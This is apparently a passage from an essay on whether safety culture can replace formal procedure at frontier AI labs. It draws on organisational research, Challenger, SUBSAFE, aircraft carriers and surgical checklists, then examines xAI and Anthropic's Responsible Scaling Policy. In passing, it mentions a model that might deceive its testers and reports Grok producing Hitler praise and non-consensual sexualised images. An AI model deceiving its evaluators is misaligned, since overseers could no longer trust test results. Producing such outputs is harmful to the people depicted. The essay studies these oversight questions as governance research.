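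In the survey, firms with more informal control also tended to use more formal control, with a correlation of 0.48. Part of this correlation may reflect managers who pay close attention to a project in every way at once, or executives who rate their firm highly on everything. A second executive answered the same questions at 91 of the firms, and the main result held when the researchers included those answers.

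The survey is a rather indirect test of Mintzberg's thesis, though, because a manager can praise a team whose members share no beliefs. The data also come from a single point in time, so they cannot establish that the controls caused the performance. Finally, Kreutzer and colleagues assume that formal and informal controls reward the same behaviour. At a lab where written reviews required caution but colleagues admired speed, there would be little reason to expect the two kinds of control to reinforce each other.

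They also review how formal control can weaken the culture itself, which the equation leaves out. People may read close monitoring as a sign of distrust. In one earlier case study, a new organisation's formal controls became so punitive that its employees eventually walked out. A rule that damages the culture enough could therefore leave a lab worse off, even if rules and culture are complements.

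Tiwana (2010), in *Systems Development Ambidexterity*, described considerable disagreement among researchers who study software projects about whether formal and informal controls strengthen or weaken each other, and treated them as capable of both. In the 2020s, the discussion has moved towards how managers apply controls as well as which ones they choose. According to *Control-Style Ambidexterity and Information Systems Project Performance*, recent studies indicate that choosing one approach over the other no longer seems viable. These studies examine whether projects succeed, but a project can succeed by finishing on time and within budget and still produce something dangerous.

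### Safety climate and accidents

Research on workplace accidents usually uses safety climate as a proxy for culture. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) defines safety climate as employees' perceptions of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies from industries including mining, health care and offshore oil. Safe behaviour was most strongly linked to knowledge of safety and motivation to work safely, and its link to climate was only slightly weaker. Accidents and injuries were most strongly linked to the climate that members of a work group shared. *How Is Safety Climate Formed?* (He and colleagues, 2019) notes that other meta-analyses also find that climate predicts safety.

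The result for groups gives some support to the view that shared norms do something one person's conscience can't, but it rests partly on small samples. One study covered 10 chemical industry workplaces, another 21 chemical processing groups and another 33 groups of hospital staff. Most of the 90 studies also measured climate and outcomes at about the same time, so the climate scores may partly reflect earlier accidents, which can easily lower workers' opinion of their employer's safety practices. The injury figures are doubtful too. Beus and colleagues cite an audit suggesting that American workers leave up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus.

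The larger difficulty for Mintzberg's claim is how climate is defined. A worker who says that her employer enforces its safety procedures raises the climate score, so a company can score well because its formal process is good. Because the score mixes F and C, we can't infer the sign of d from a link between the score and accidents. If anything, the definition suggests that workers judge how much their employer cares partly by what it does with its procedures.

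The accidents in these studies also mostly hurt the workers themselves. A roofer has a personal reason to clip on his harness, whatever his colleagues believe. The people a dangerous AI model might harm are mostly strangers to the staff who release it, so a lab's culture would have to supply more of the motive to be careful.

### Teams that wrote their own rules

Case studies can show in more detail than survey scores what happens when managers remove formal supervision. For *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993), James Barker observed a small American circuit-board maker that he called ISE Communications. In 1988 the company replaced its shop-floor supervisors with self-managing teams, whose members had to organise their own work and deal with problems themselves.

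At first the teams spent a lot of time discussing what the company's stated values meant in practice. They agreed that everyone should take personal responsibility for getting orders to customers on time. When an order was running late, people stayed to finish it without a manager telling them to. This is more or less what Mintzberg's theory predicts.

Then the company took on more workers, who had not been part of the early discussions. Longer-serving members told them what the team expected, and the understanding became a rule. In time the teams wrote some of their rules down. Under one, anyone who came in late for a third time and did nothing to correct it would be out. A worker told Barker that he used to be able to relax when the boss was away, but now the whole team was watching him. Barker concluded that the workers' own rules controlled them more powerfully than the old hierarchy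 had.

Shared values did replace supervisors at ISE, which counts in Mintzberg's favour, but they replaced rules only briefly. Mintzberg expected norms to harden into rules as an organisation ages. At ISE this took only a few years, and the operating core wrote the rules without help from a technostructure. A lab that dispensed with its procedure writers might therefore find its engineers writing procedures instead. The engineers might well follow these more willingly because they wrote them. But the rules at ISE were about attendance and delivery, and a team that can shame a member into staying late to ship an order can also shame one who wants to delay a release. Barker also studied only ISE, and had no similar company without teams to compare it with.

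### A business school that rejected its reformers

*Crossing Mother* (Dunbar, Dutton and Torbert, 1982) describes a business school whose members used formal means to defend a shared belief. The school was part of an American university founded by a Protestant church. The university relied on local donors to balance its budget, and its senior staff believed that its survival depended on not offending them. They discussed potentially controversial ideas with community representatives first and dropped those that caused alarm.

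After an internal review rated the school's teaching and research poorly, a group of wealthy businessmen set up a foundation to improve it and helped to choose a new dean. The dean wanted the school to be nationally recognised within ten years. He began with a week-long workshop for 75 people, run by outside consultants and meant to instil new norms. Most existing staff could not understand his ideas, and some attacked him for not spending the new money on their salaries. He then hired young academics from elsewhere who shared his enthusiasm for experiment. They abolished every course requirement except one, a new course on how students could design their own education.

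To introduce it, they put up a 200-foot inflatable plastic tunnel outside the school and invited students to a "disorientation". Within about three hours the fire brigade had surrounded it and the fire marshal was demanding a tent permit. After long negotiations he let it stand for one night. Senior staff meanwhile persuaded the FBI to investigate the lecturer who had done most to promote the event. He had hung a parachute in his office and told the campus newspaper, in coarse terms, what he thought of traditional education. The FBI found nothing. In the first week of classes, the heads of the foundation and of the university's board told the dean that the funding would stop if the lecturer stayed, even if he changed his behaviour. The lecturer resigned within the month. The dean left within two years, and few of the reformers remained after five years.

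Dunbar and colleagues distinguish deviance (breaking with expected behaviour) from heresy (questioning the beliefs behind it). Most people accept that an organisation may punish deviance but think it should not punish heresy. The reformers' strange behaviour made them easy to remove, and the argument about education never really took place. Someone who doubts her lab's view of which dangers matter might last longer there if she follows every procedure, because her colleagues could then object only to her opinion.

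In this case, strong shared belief did not remove the need for formal control. People who held it used whatever formal powers they had, including control of the budget, and university administrators later held up the dean by demanding lengthy explanations for his requests. The permit may have been different, since a large plastic tunnel full of students could be a real fire hazard. The account should also be read with some caution because its authors seem to have been among the reformers. They cite their own earlier articles on the new teaching and concede that insiders who study such changes would struggle to be objective. They do criticise the reformers for never examining their own ideology or trying to understand the local one.

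### What a fast-growing lab has and lacks

A frontier lab meets one of Ouchi's conditions fairly well, since a manager cannot easily judge how hard a researcher looked for danger. It is harder to tell whether a lab meets his condition of shared goals. Even staff who worry about AI can disagree about what to do, and any who own shares may gain from an early release. Ouchi's clans have little protection against members who act on a financial interest of this kind.

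A fast-growing lab lacks stable membership. If it doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, half the staff have been there for less than a year and three quarters for less than two. If it still doubles but a tenth of the existing staff leave during the year, newcomers make up 55% of the staff at the end of the year. Newcomers may be excellent and sincerely concerned about safety, but they can't yet know the precedents that long-serving colleagues use to judge when a small rise in a test score justifies a phone call at night.

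Professional training could make up for some of this. Ouchi counted professions as possible clans, and a surgeon who changes hospitals brings her profession's norms with her. AI researchers move between labs too, but they have no common licence or exam, and their shared education is mostly about making models work.

Size also matters, because the subtle signals that hold a clan together pass only between people who work closely. Ten people who have built and tested models together for several years might safely leave many of their own decisions to shared norms, but a release involves far more people, many of whom have never met. Even the small team would have to hire carefully, since the teams at ISE turned their understandings into rules when people joined who had not helped form them.

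## What do spaceflight, submarines, aircraft carriers and surgery show?

In the studies so far, a bad decision mostly cost a company money or hurt its own workers. NASA, the US Navy and hospitals make decisions that many other people's lives depend on, as a lab does when it releases a model. These organizations also differ in how strongly their members share beliefs and how much written procedure they use. We can't learn from four hand-picked cases how often culture and rules reinforce each other, but we can see in much more detail how each one fails.

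### Challenger and the growth of acceptable damage

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to seal it, the second as a backup for the first. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for more than eight years that the design had problems.

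The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that a 1977 test showed the joint opening slightly under pressure, although the designers had expected it to close. One NASA engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring that it should never have reached. A year later, NASA officials accepted that the backup ring might not seal and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a working backup, so managers signed a waiver in March 1983, days before the next launch.

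Two more rings came back burned in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Reviewers approved further flights on that margin of five thousandths of an inch. One of the safety checks may have made the damage more common. Workers tested the seals by forcing air into the joint, and they had recently raised the pressure. The air probably blew holes in the protective putty, which let jets of hot gas through to the ring. Only one of the main booster joints had shown damage in the first nine flights, but more than half the flights after the change had damage.

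The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, calls this process the normalisation of deviance. NASA accepted one anomaly, then more and more, until flying with damaged O-rings was routine. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why this made sense to the engineers at the time. A flight with less damage often followed one with more, so they thought they had fixed the problem. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again, and others happened so often that they looked like normal behaviour. The engineers did stop flights to repair other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, when the danger was clear, so they weren't reckless in general.

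NASA had plenty of formal process too. Before every launch, a four-level review examined the engineers' risk assessment. The review was adversarial and open to all, but the people at each level depended on the project engineers for information, so they tended to pass the same conclusion upwards. The safety staff relied on the programme for funding and could not run their own tests. Vaughan also found that following the rules made people more confident, because they believed they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

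Vaughan and the Commission disagree about what went wrong. The Commission emphasised that managers kept problems from their superiors, and the 1981 damage indeed never reached the top level of review for the next flight. Vaughan argues that everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings, and that the problem was how they judged the risk. By March 1984 the top reviewers had heard about the erosion and accepted it, which supports her view for the later flights. Her explanation is also more worrying, because better reporting would not have changed a judgement that the people at the top already shared.

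Some engineers objected to launching Challenger in the cold. The joint was at about 31°F, and the coldest earlier flight had been at 53°F. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use the case to argue that dissenters need protection and real influence over the decision, as well as a culture that permits dissent.

After the accident, NASA replaced managers, changed its review rules and set up a new safety office at headquarters, but the safety offices at its centres still got their money from the activities they oversaw. In 2003, 17 years after Challenger, a piece of foam damaged the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had come to accept that as well. Engineers asked for satellite images of the damage, but managers refused. Columbia broke up on its return.

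NASA's staff had a strong sense of mission, including a famous "can-do" attitude, but the mission was to fly. NASA still needed its reviews despite this shared belief, and the reviews did not correct it.

### Five reviewers who think alike

A simple calculation shows how much protection reviewers lose by agreeing with one another. Suppose that each of five reviewers misses a certain hazard 20% of the time. Let m be that 20%, n the number of reviewers and s the share of cases in which they all effectively make one common judgement. In the remaining cases they judge independently. The chance that everyone misses the hazard is then

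P = s × m + (1 − s) × mⁿ

| How often the five share one judgement | Chance that all five miss the hazard |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.032% |
| Half the time | About 10% |
| Always | 20% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds widely. Independent reviewers all miss the hazard about once in 3,000 cases. If they share a judgement half the time, they all miss it once in ten, and adding five more reviewers who think the same way barely changes that. Adding one independent reviewer to five who always agree cuts the chance that all of them miss it from 20% to 4%.

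Making reviewers more careful helps less if it also makes them judge alike. Suppose a strong safety culture halves each of five reviewers' chance of missing the hazard, from 20% to 10%, but also leads them all to the same judgment. All five will then miss it 10% of the time. Five independent reviewers who each miss it 40% of the time would all miss it only about 1% of the time. In practice, though, careless reviewers are rarely independent, because the easiest shortcut is to copy the previous review.

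The formula also leaves out removing the hazard. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Marais, Dulac and Leveson, 2004) argues that engineers usually gain more safety by eliminating a hazard or making it less likely than by adding backups. A better joint would have protected Challenger better than a fifth level of review, but no manager at NASA or Thiokol recommended redesigning it.

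### SUBSAFE and the memory of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963, the American submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best explanation. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface. During Thresher's last overhaul, inspectors had tested 145 of her roughly 3,000 joints of this kind, on the condition that the tests did not delay the vessel, and found 14% substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard.

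The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months. It covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Within that scope, the Navy certifies the design, materials, construction and testing. Workers sign a record of each job, independent staff check the records, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. Without the records it will not certify the vessel, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The Navy therefore relies very little on trusting a committed colleague to have done the job properly.

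Auditors examine each new or overhauled submarine before its sea trials. They also periodically audit every organisation that does SUBSAFE work, including shipyards, contractors and the headquarters of the Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs the programme. A programme manager responsible for cost and schedule presents the evidence for certification to a technical expert and a safety office representative, and any of the three can stop the process. Only the technical side can approve an exception to a requirement. At NASA, by contrast, the officials who signed the O-ring waiver were also responsible for getting shuttles into space.

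The Navy also deliberately shapes what its staff believe. In compulsory annual training, they watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. NAVSEA's *Thresher 59th Remembrance, SUBSAFE Program* (2022) reported that the command still held a ceremony for the crew almost six decades later. Mintzberg would call the story of Thresher a saga, but the Navy schedules its retelling in training rather than relying on people to pass it on.

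Even so, the culture weakened. In the mid-1980s, auditors found discrepancies in SUBSAFE work, and a group of senior reviewers concluded that past success had made people complacent. Staff had begun to treat requirements as goals. The loss of Challenger added urgency to the review. People who have grown complacent together have trouble noticing it, so it helped that the Navy had auditors whose job was to check the work against a written standard.

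Sullivan reported that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Over the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 13. Rear Admiral J. Clarke Orzalli, a former chairman of the programme's oversight committee, wrote that the Navy had still lost no certified submarine after 50 years.

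The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect. Losses had already become less frequent by 1963, with only three since the Second World War, including Thresher. At that rate we would expect about seven in the next 40 years, still far more than the one that was lost. Some of the improvement may also have come from the Navy replacing its diesel submarines with nuclear ones and learning from experience in other ways. Accounts of Scorpion's loss differ. Kroll and colleagues count her as covered by the programme and blame an overhaul that the Navy cut short to get her back into service. Sullivan testified that she was not certified and that SUBSAFE would not have prevented her loss. He was well placed to know whether she was certified, though he was speaking for the programme.

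The record is strong evidence that the Navy's whole approach worked, but it doesn't show how much was due to the audits and how much to the training, because the Navy introduced both across its fleet. The Navy doesn't distinguish much between them. In a presentation on the programme, Eccles lists documentation and audits among the "elements of a culture of safety".

### Who gives the orders on a flight deck?

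Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land aircraft at short intervals on a crowded deck with very few serious accidents. Researchers call organisations with such records high-reliability organisations. Rochlin and colleagues had expected a ship run by formal rules, orders and salutes, and the crews' adaptability surprised them. When an aircraft is seconds from landing, nobody has time to consult a superior. Even the most junior sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger, and isn't punished for being wrong.

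Of the four cases, aircraft carriers fit Mintzberg's claim best. Sailors with a common idea of what matters act without waiting for supervision, and their officers trust them to. But the crews also rely on procedure. Rochlin and colleagues write that the operation is so complex that nobody on or off the ship can know every task it involves. The work is divided among small groups, each with its own routines, and crews take many formal and informal rules for granted. A sailor can recognise trouble quickly because everyone else on deck is doing a familiar job in the expected way. Shared norms therefore replaced direct orders at the busiest moments, but they probably depended on the written routines.

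The carriers are also a partial counterexample to Ouchi's view that high turnover would stop people from learning unwritten traditions. Sailors come and go all the time, and the Navy copes by training them constantly. A fast-growing lab might be able to do the same, but carrier crews practise the same launches and landings repeatedly, while researchers training a new model are partly doing something for the first time.

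The high-reliability researchers picked organisations because they performed well and did not compare them with similar ones that performed badly, so a practice common on good ships may be just as common on poor ones. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the researchers studied parts of organisations, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole. It also retells a story about a gun crew in which nobody could explain one soldier's duty until a veteran of the First World War recognised it as holding the horses. The book suggests that reliable organisations probably keep obsolete routines too. An outsider who copied a carrier's procedures would have trouble telling which ones kept people safe.

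### A checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Surgery is the only one of these cases with a single written procedure that researchers could study across thousands of patients. Under the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist, the team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room to confirm details such as the patient's identity, allergies and the number of sponges used. Team members also introduce themselves by name, partly to make it easier for a nurse to challenge a surgeon.

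In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues published a study of eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. They compared the outcomes of surgical patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist with those of a second group afterwards. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues published a much larger study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, which had begun to require public reports on how often hospitals used a checklist. They compared the three months before each hospital adopted one with three months afterwards.

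| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the first study and by about 9% in Ontario, where the fall could easily have been chance. The Ontario data were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That is strong evidence against a province-wide benefit as large as the one Haynes found, but it doesn't show that checklists are useless.

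Lucian Leape, a surgeon and researcher on patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the hospitals had probably not really used the checklist. They reported using it in nearly all operations, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing his hands. Leape thought teams needed training, local adaptation and much more than three months. If he is right, the formal process had little effect in Ontario because the people applying it did not believe in it.

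Poor uptake could explain the whole gap only if uptake was very low. If the checklist cuts deaths by 47% when a team really uses it and has no effect otherwise, a 9% fall would mean that Ontario's teams really used it in only about one operation in five. Even a 20% fall would imply about two in five.

The other explanation is that the first study overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, and staff who know that researchers are watching may take more care. The number of deaths was small (fewer than 100). In the four richer hospitals, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance, and Ontario's hospitals resemble those much more than the poorer ones. The proportion of patients who received all six basic safety measures that Haynes's team tracked rose only from 34% to 57%, which seems a modest change to have almost halved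 deaths by itself.

Another trial, published by Arvid Haugen and colleagues in 2015, avoided some of these problems. Surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the overall fall in deaths was again too small to rule out chance. The studies suggest that the checklist can prevent complications where teams take it seriously, and that its effect on deaths is smaller than the first results implied. Both explanations for the Ontario result are probably partly right. None of the three studies measured how strongly each team believed in safety, so they can't show that belief made the difference.

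### Can managers install a safety culture?

Kroll and colleagues warn against turning these cases into a list of things for a lab to copy, such as a recording of a disaster, a right to stop the work and a checklist. Borrowing from the sociologist Susan Silbey, they object to engineers who treat culture like an operating system to be installed. In their view, a culture grows out of an organisation's history and its distribution of power. It affects which actions people see as legitimate, but that isn't enough to put those actions into effect. For example, a junior pilot may feel free to overrule a senior one, but her decision will stand only if the organisation has already agreed to accept the consequences of a false alarm.

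The psychologist James Reason (1997) took nearly the opposite position. He argued that an organisation can engineer a safety culture by identifying its essential components and assembling them, and that the culture grows gradually through persistent practice, whereas changes of attitude after a disaster tend to fade. SUBSAFE partly supports both views. The Navy built its safety culture partly through training sessions, signatures and audits, as Reason would recommend. But the programme started after 129 deaths, in a service with strict discipline and a single main product, and these measures did not prevent complacency 20 years later.

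The disagreement matters in practice for OpenAI, whose training guidelines require a staff member to write a report arguing against each safety case. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not authentic or the group saw it as a formality. They add that a critic needs independence, information and influence. By that standard, requiring the training team to answer the report is useful because it gives the critic some influence, but a writer who hopes to join that team may lack independence.

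### How far the cases apply to AI

Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that AI is too new to learn from other industries. Their best example comes from software. Large internet companies agree in advance on how much a service may fail, and once it exceeds that limit, engineers can hold back new features until it is stable again. Executives can usually overrule the engineers, but doing so has some downside for the executives. Kroll and colleagues think the arrangement works mainly because engineers persuaded company leaders to commit to a long-term reputation for reliability before the pressure to release something new arose. Where safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests as well as its short-term ones, they expect that pressure for safety will have to come from outside, for instance from regulators.

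Their argument covers only part of a frontier lab's work. They write mainly about systems already in use and the people those systems harm now, and they explicitly set aside risks from hypothetical future AI, which are a large part of what the labs' safety frameworks address. An outage is also easy to recognise, because engineers know within minutes that a service is down and usually agree on what counts as working.

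Submarines are a poor match for a similar reason. The Navy knows that water must stay out and can specify how strong a pipe joint must be. Nobody can yet write an equivalent standard for a model that might deceive its testers or help with an attack no one has thought of. SUBSAFE's methods should transfer best to narrow tasks where a lab knows exactly what it wants, such as proving who had access to a model or that staff tested the version they released. For other tasks, a signed record would show that someone had run a test, but not whether the test was any good.

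The space shuttle is a much closer comparison for an AI lab. Its operators came to treat an experimental machine as routine, while its flights kept producing odd but not disastrous results. A lab that releases a model with a slightly worrying score and sees no harm follow is in much the same position as the engineers who got their boosters back with burned O-rings. The risk may have been small, or the lab may have been lucky, and its staff will find the first explanation more comfortable.

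Labs also can't expect to learn whether their safety practices work by counting disasters. Urbach's team studied more than 215,000 operations and still could not tell whether the checklist saved lives. A lab releases a handful of major models a year and hopes never to see the disaster it is trying to prevent. It has to learn from smaller events, such as an unexplained test result or a safeguard that failed without consequences. That requires staff who are curious enough to report these events and a procedure that obliges someone else to look into them.

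## Has any AI lab relied on culture in place of process?

In February 2026, Elon Musk publicly defended running his AI lab, xAI, without a safety department. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had just merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, and staff were leaving. Hayden Field reported in The Verge that former employees thought the lab had almost abandoned safety. The blogger thezvi posted some of the article's quotations on X and Musk replied, as thezvi recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk wrote that at xAI "everyone's job is safety", and he dismissed the alternative as "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that SpaceX and his car company, Tesla, have no safety teams but make the safest rocket and the safest car.

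Mintzberg's argument depends on members really sharing the belief. Musk assumed that they did and went straight to the conclusion. Musk's separate complaint about powerless departments has some merit. NASA's safety staff could not run their own tests before Challenger, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot veto a release. But a company can also respond by giving the department power. Thezvi agrees that everyone should take responsibility for safety, but points out that the same is true of security, recruiting and cost control, and nobody concludes that a company can do without dedicated teams for those.

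### What former staff said about xAI

Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported that two co-founders and at least six other researchers had left xAI within a few weeks. One of the co-founders, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety. Their departures left six of the 12 founders, and Musk attributed some of the exits to a reorganisation. By mid-March only two founders remained (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). Musk promised to rebuild the lab "from the foundations up" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*). Wayt, in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, later counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had left since SpaceX took over.

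Two former employees described the lab's safety work to The Verge on condition of anonymity. One called safety "a dead org" and said the company had let its safety team go, leaving little review of its models beyond basic filters for material such as child abuse images. The other said engineers put changes straight into the live product, for a long time without any human review. As The Decoder also reported, this second source believed Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Their account fits what the company did in public, though former employees may well hold grudges.

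In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework and promised an update within three months, but it had not published one five months later. In July it launched a major new model, Grok 4, without any safety reports (Nolan, 2025). That summer Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI had to change it. Late in the year, users flooded X with sexualised images that Grok had made of real people without their consent, allegedly including children. xAI eventually said that it had blocked such images.

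Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit by the engineer Devin Kim, who says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. He says he complained repeatedly to his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety, and that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders.

xAI has at times had safety staff. In an undated job advertisement, *Manager, Safety Operations*, the company warned applicants that they might see violent threats and pornography, which suggests that the job involved moderating content. A person in that job could deal with some of the harm Grok caused, but would not normally decide whether a new model was safe to release.

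### Cars and rockets answer to outsiders

Musk's comparison with Tesla and SpaceX leaves out the formal process that outsiders impose on them. In the United States, a carmaker must certify that its vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had investigated deadly crashes involving Teslas, and that Musk had accused it of holding back self-driving technology.

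A rocket company needs a launch licence from the Federal Aviation Administration, whose 2020 licensing rules required operators to maintain a safety organisation with a named safety official. Musk also wrote that NASA trusts SpaceX's Dragon capsule most to carry astronauts, but NASA certified Dragon before the capsule began regular crewed flights. Minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) listed NASA, the Department of Defense and the Federal Trade Commission among the agencies with authority over Musk's companies.

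Tesla and SpaceX also have safety staff. Thezvi names an environmental, health and safety team at Tesla, and teams for flight safety and mission assurance at SpaceX. The trade magazine ISHN once found Tesla advertising for a manager to lead up to four safety engineers and technicians, though the job concerned factory safety. Thezvi also disputes that Tesla makes the safest car, but the evidence is rather weak because it comes from asking four chatbots.

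Perhaps Musk meant only that these companies have no separate department responsible for product safety, and that the engineers who design a part also have to make it safe. That is a sensible way to build a rocket, partly because failure is easy to see and expensive for the company, which loses the rocket. When Grok undressed strangers in pictures, the harm fell on the strangers. The FAA could also refuse SpaceX a licence if its engineers became careless, whereas xAI needed nobody's permission to release Grok 4. SpaceX has since agreed with the White House to form an internal safety team for its AI work, under an accord covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

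### Did xAI have a culture to rely on?

Musk has warned about AI for years and once called it more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In the podcast that thezvi discusses, he said xAI's mission was to understand the universe. He thought it foolish to expect humans to keep control of AI vastly more intelligent than themselves, although its makers could try to give it good values. He also described his "maniacal" sense of urgency and said he sets deadlines he expects to miss half the time. Staff could share all these beliefs and still have no reason to hold back a release, and the urgency would push them to go ahead with it.

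One of The Verge's sources said that people survived at xAI by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants". This fits Mintzberg's autocracy better than his missionary organisation. Some staff clearly did care about safety, since The Verge also reported that many were disillusioned by the company's disregard for it. But staff who leave cannot pass their habits on, and with 10 of its 12 founders gone, xAI no longer had the stable membership that Ouchi thought a clan needed.

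So the case does not really test Mintzberg's thesis. A lab with little formal process and a weak safety culture can show that lacking both is bad, but not whether culture can replace process. Testing that would require a lab with a strong culture and few rules. Musk's statement is still useful as a warning, because a lab can easily announce that safety is everyone's job whether or not it is true.

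### How missionary is Anthropic?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a better claim to a strong safety culture. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and it describes itself as an AI safety and research company. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint some of its directors. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

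The pledge is some evidence that the founders' commitment is more than what Mintzberg called calculated identification. But they still have an interest in a high share price, and the pledge may even make that interest feel charitable. It is also weak evidence about the commitment of the thousands of people who joined later for good pay and interesting work.

In other ways Anthropic is a poor match for the missionary type. It depends on some of the scarcest experts in the world, as a meritocracy does, and a founder still runs it. It has let outsiders in, taking billions from investors and giving staff of the evaluation group METR access much like an employee's. It also changes its policies more readily than a typical missionary organization, having issued nine versions of its main safety policy in less than three years. Anthropic is probably best described as a hybrid, with a stronger declared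 mission than most companies and an unusual amount of expertise.

### Three years of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models.

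A year later, Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates, the company checked how well it had kept its own rules and reported four lapses:

- It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had changed the tasks in its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which the wording arguably required.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts.
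- It had not designed the tests in one area to show that the model was far enough below a threshold. The policy had called for a sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk. The third seems the most serious, since a model will look safer than it is if testers don't push it hard. The late tests probably mattered least, but nobody could have noticed a three-day delay if the company had relied on its staff to test models when they thought it wise. Because the rule was written down, Anthropic could discover that people who presumably cared had still fallen short of it.

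The company then changed several of the rules to fit what it had been doing. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had made teams test often instead of well. It also dropped the sixfold margin because nobody knew how to measure it reliably. Both reasons are plausible, but NASA's managers also had plausible reasons when they signed the waiver for the O-rings, so someone without a stake in the schedule needs to check them. The same revision, version 2.0, also added some process. It required staff to write reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, and it gave more duties to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy.

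Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it decided that its ASL-3 security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee determined to steal a model. It argued that the main danger at this level came from many users getting round a model's safeguards, and that theft by an insider would hardly affect that danger. Eight days later it applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

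Anthropic applied the standard to Opus 4 without having established that the model needed it, because it could no longer rule out that it did. The policy thus required a demanding precaution in a doubtful case, which is the purpose of setting a threshold in advance. A sceptic could still fairly say that Anthropic loosened a rule just before it would have become burdensome.

### What the 2026 rewrite took out and put in

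In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The table compares the old approach with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop | Whenever a dangerous model lacks the required safeguards, whatever rivals do | In a few situations that depend on what rivals have done |
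| Safeguards for future models | Standards attached to capability thresholds | A strong argument that the model is safe, with the details left open |
| Reports on risk | Reports on particular models | Risk Reports every three to six months on the company's models together, with extra reports in some cases |
| Plans | No separate public roadmap | Public goals with target dates, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments |
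| Outside review | Experts give input on assessments | Outside reviewers publish their own views, in some cases as a requirement |

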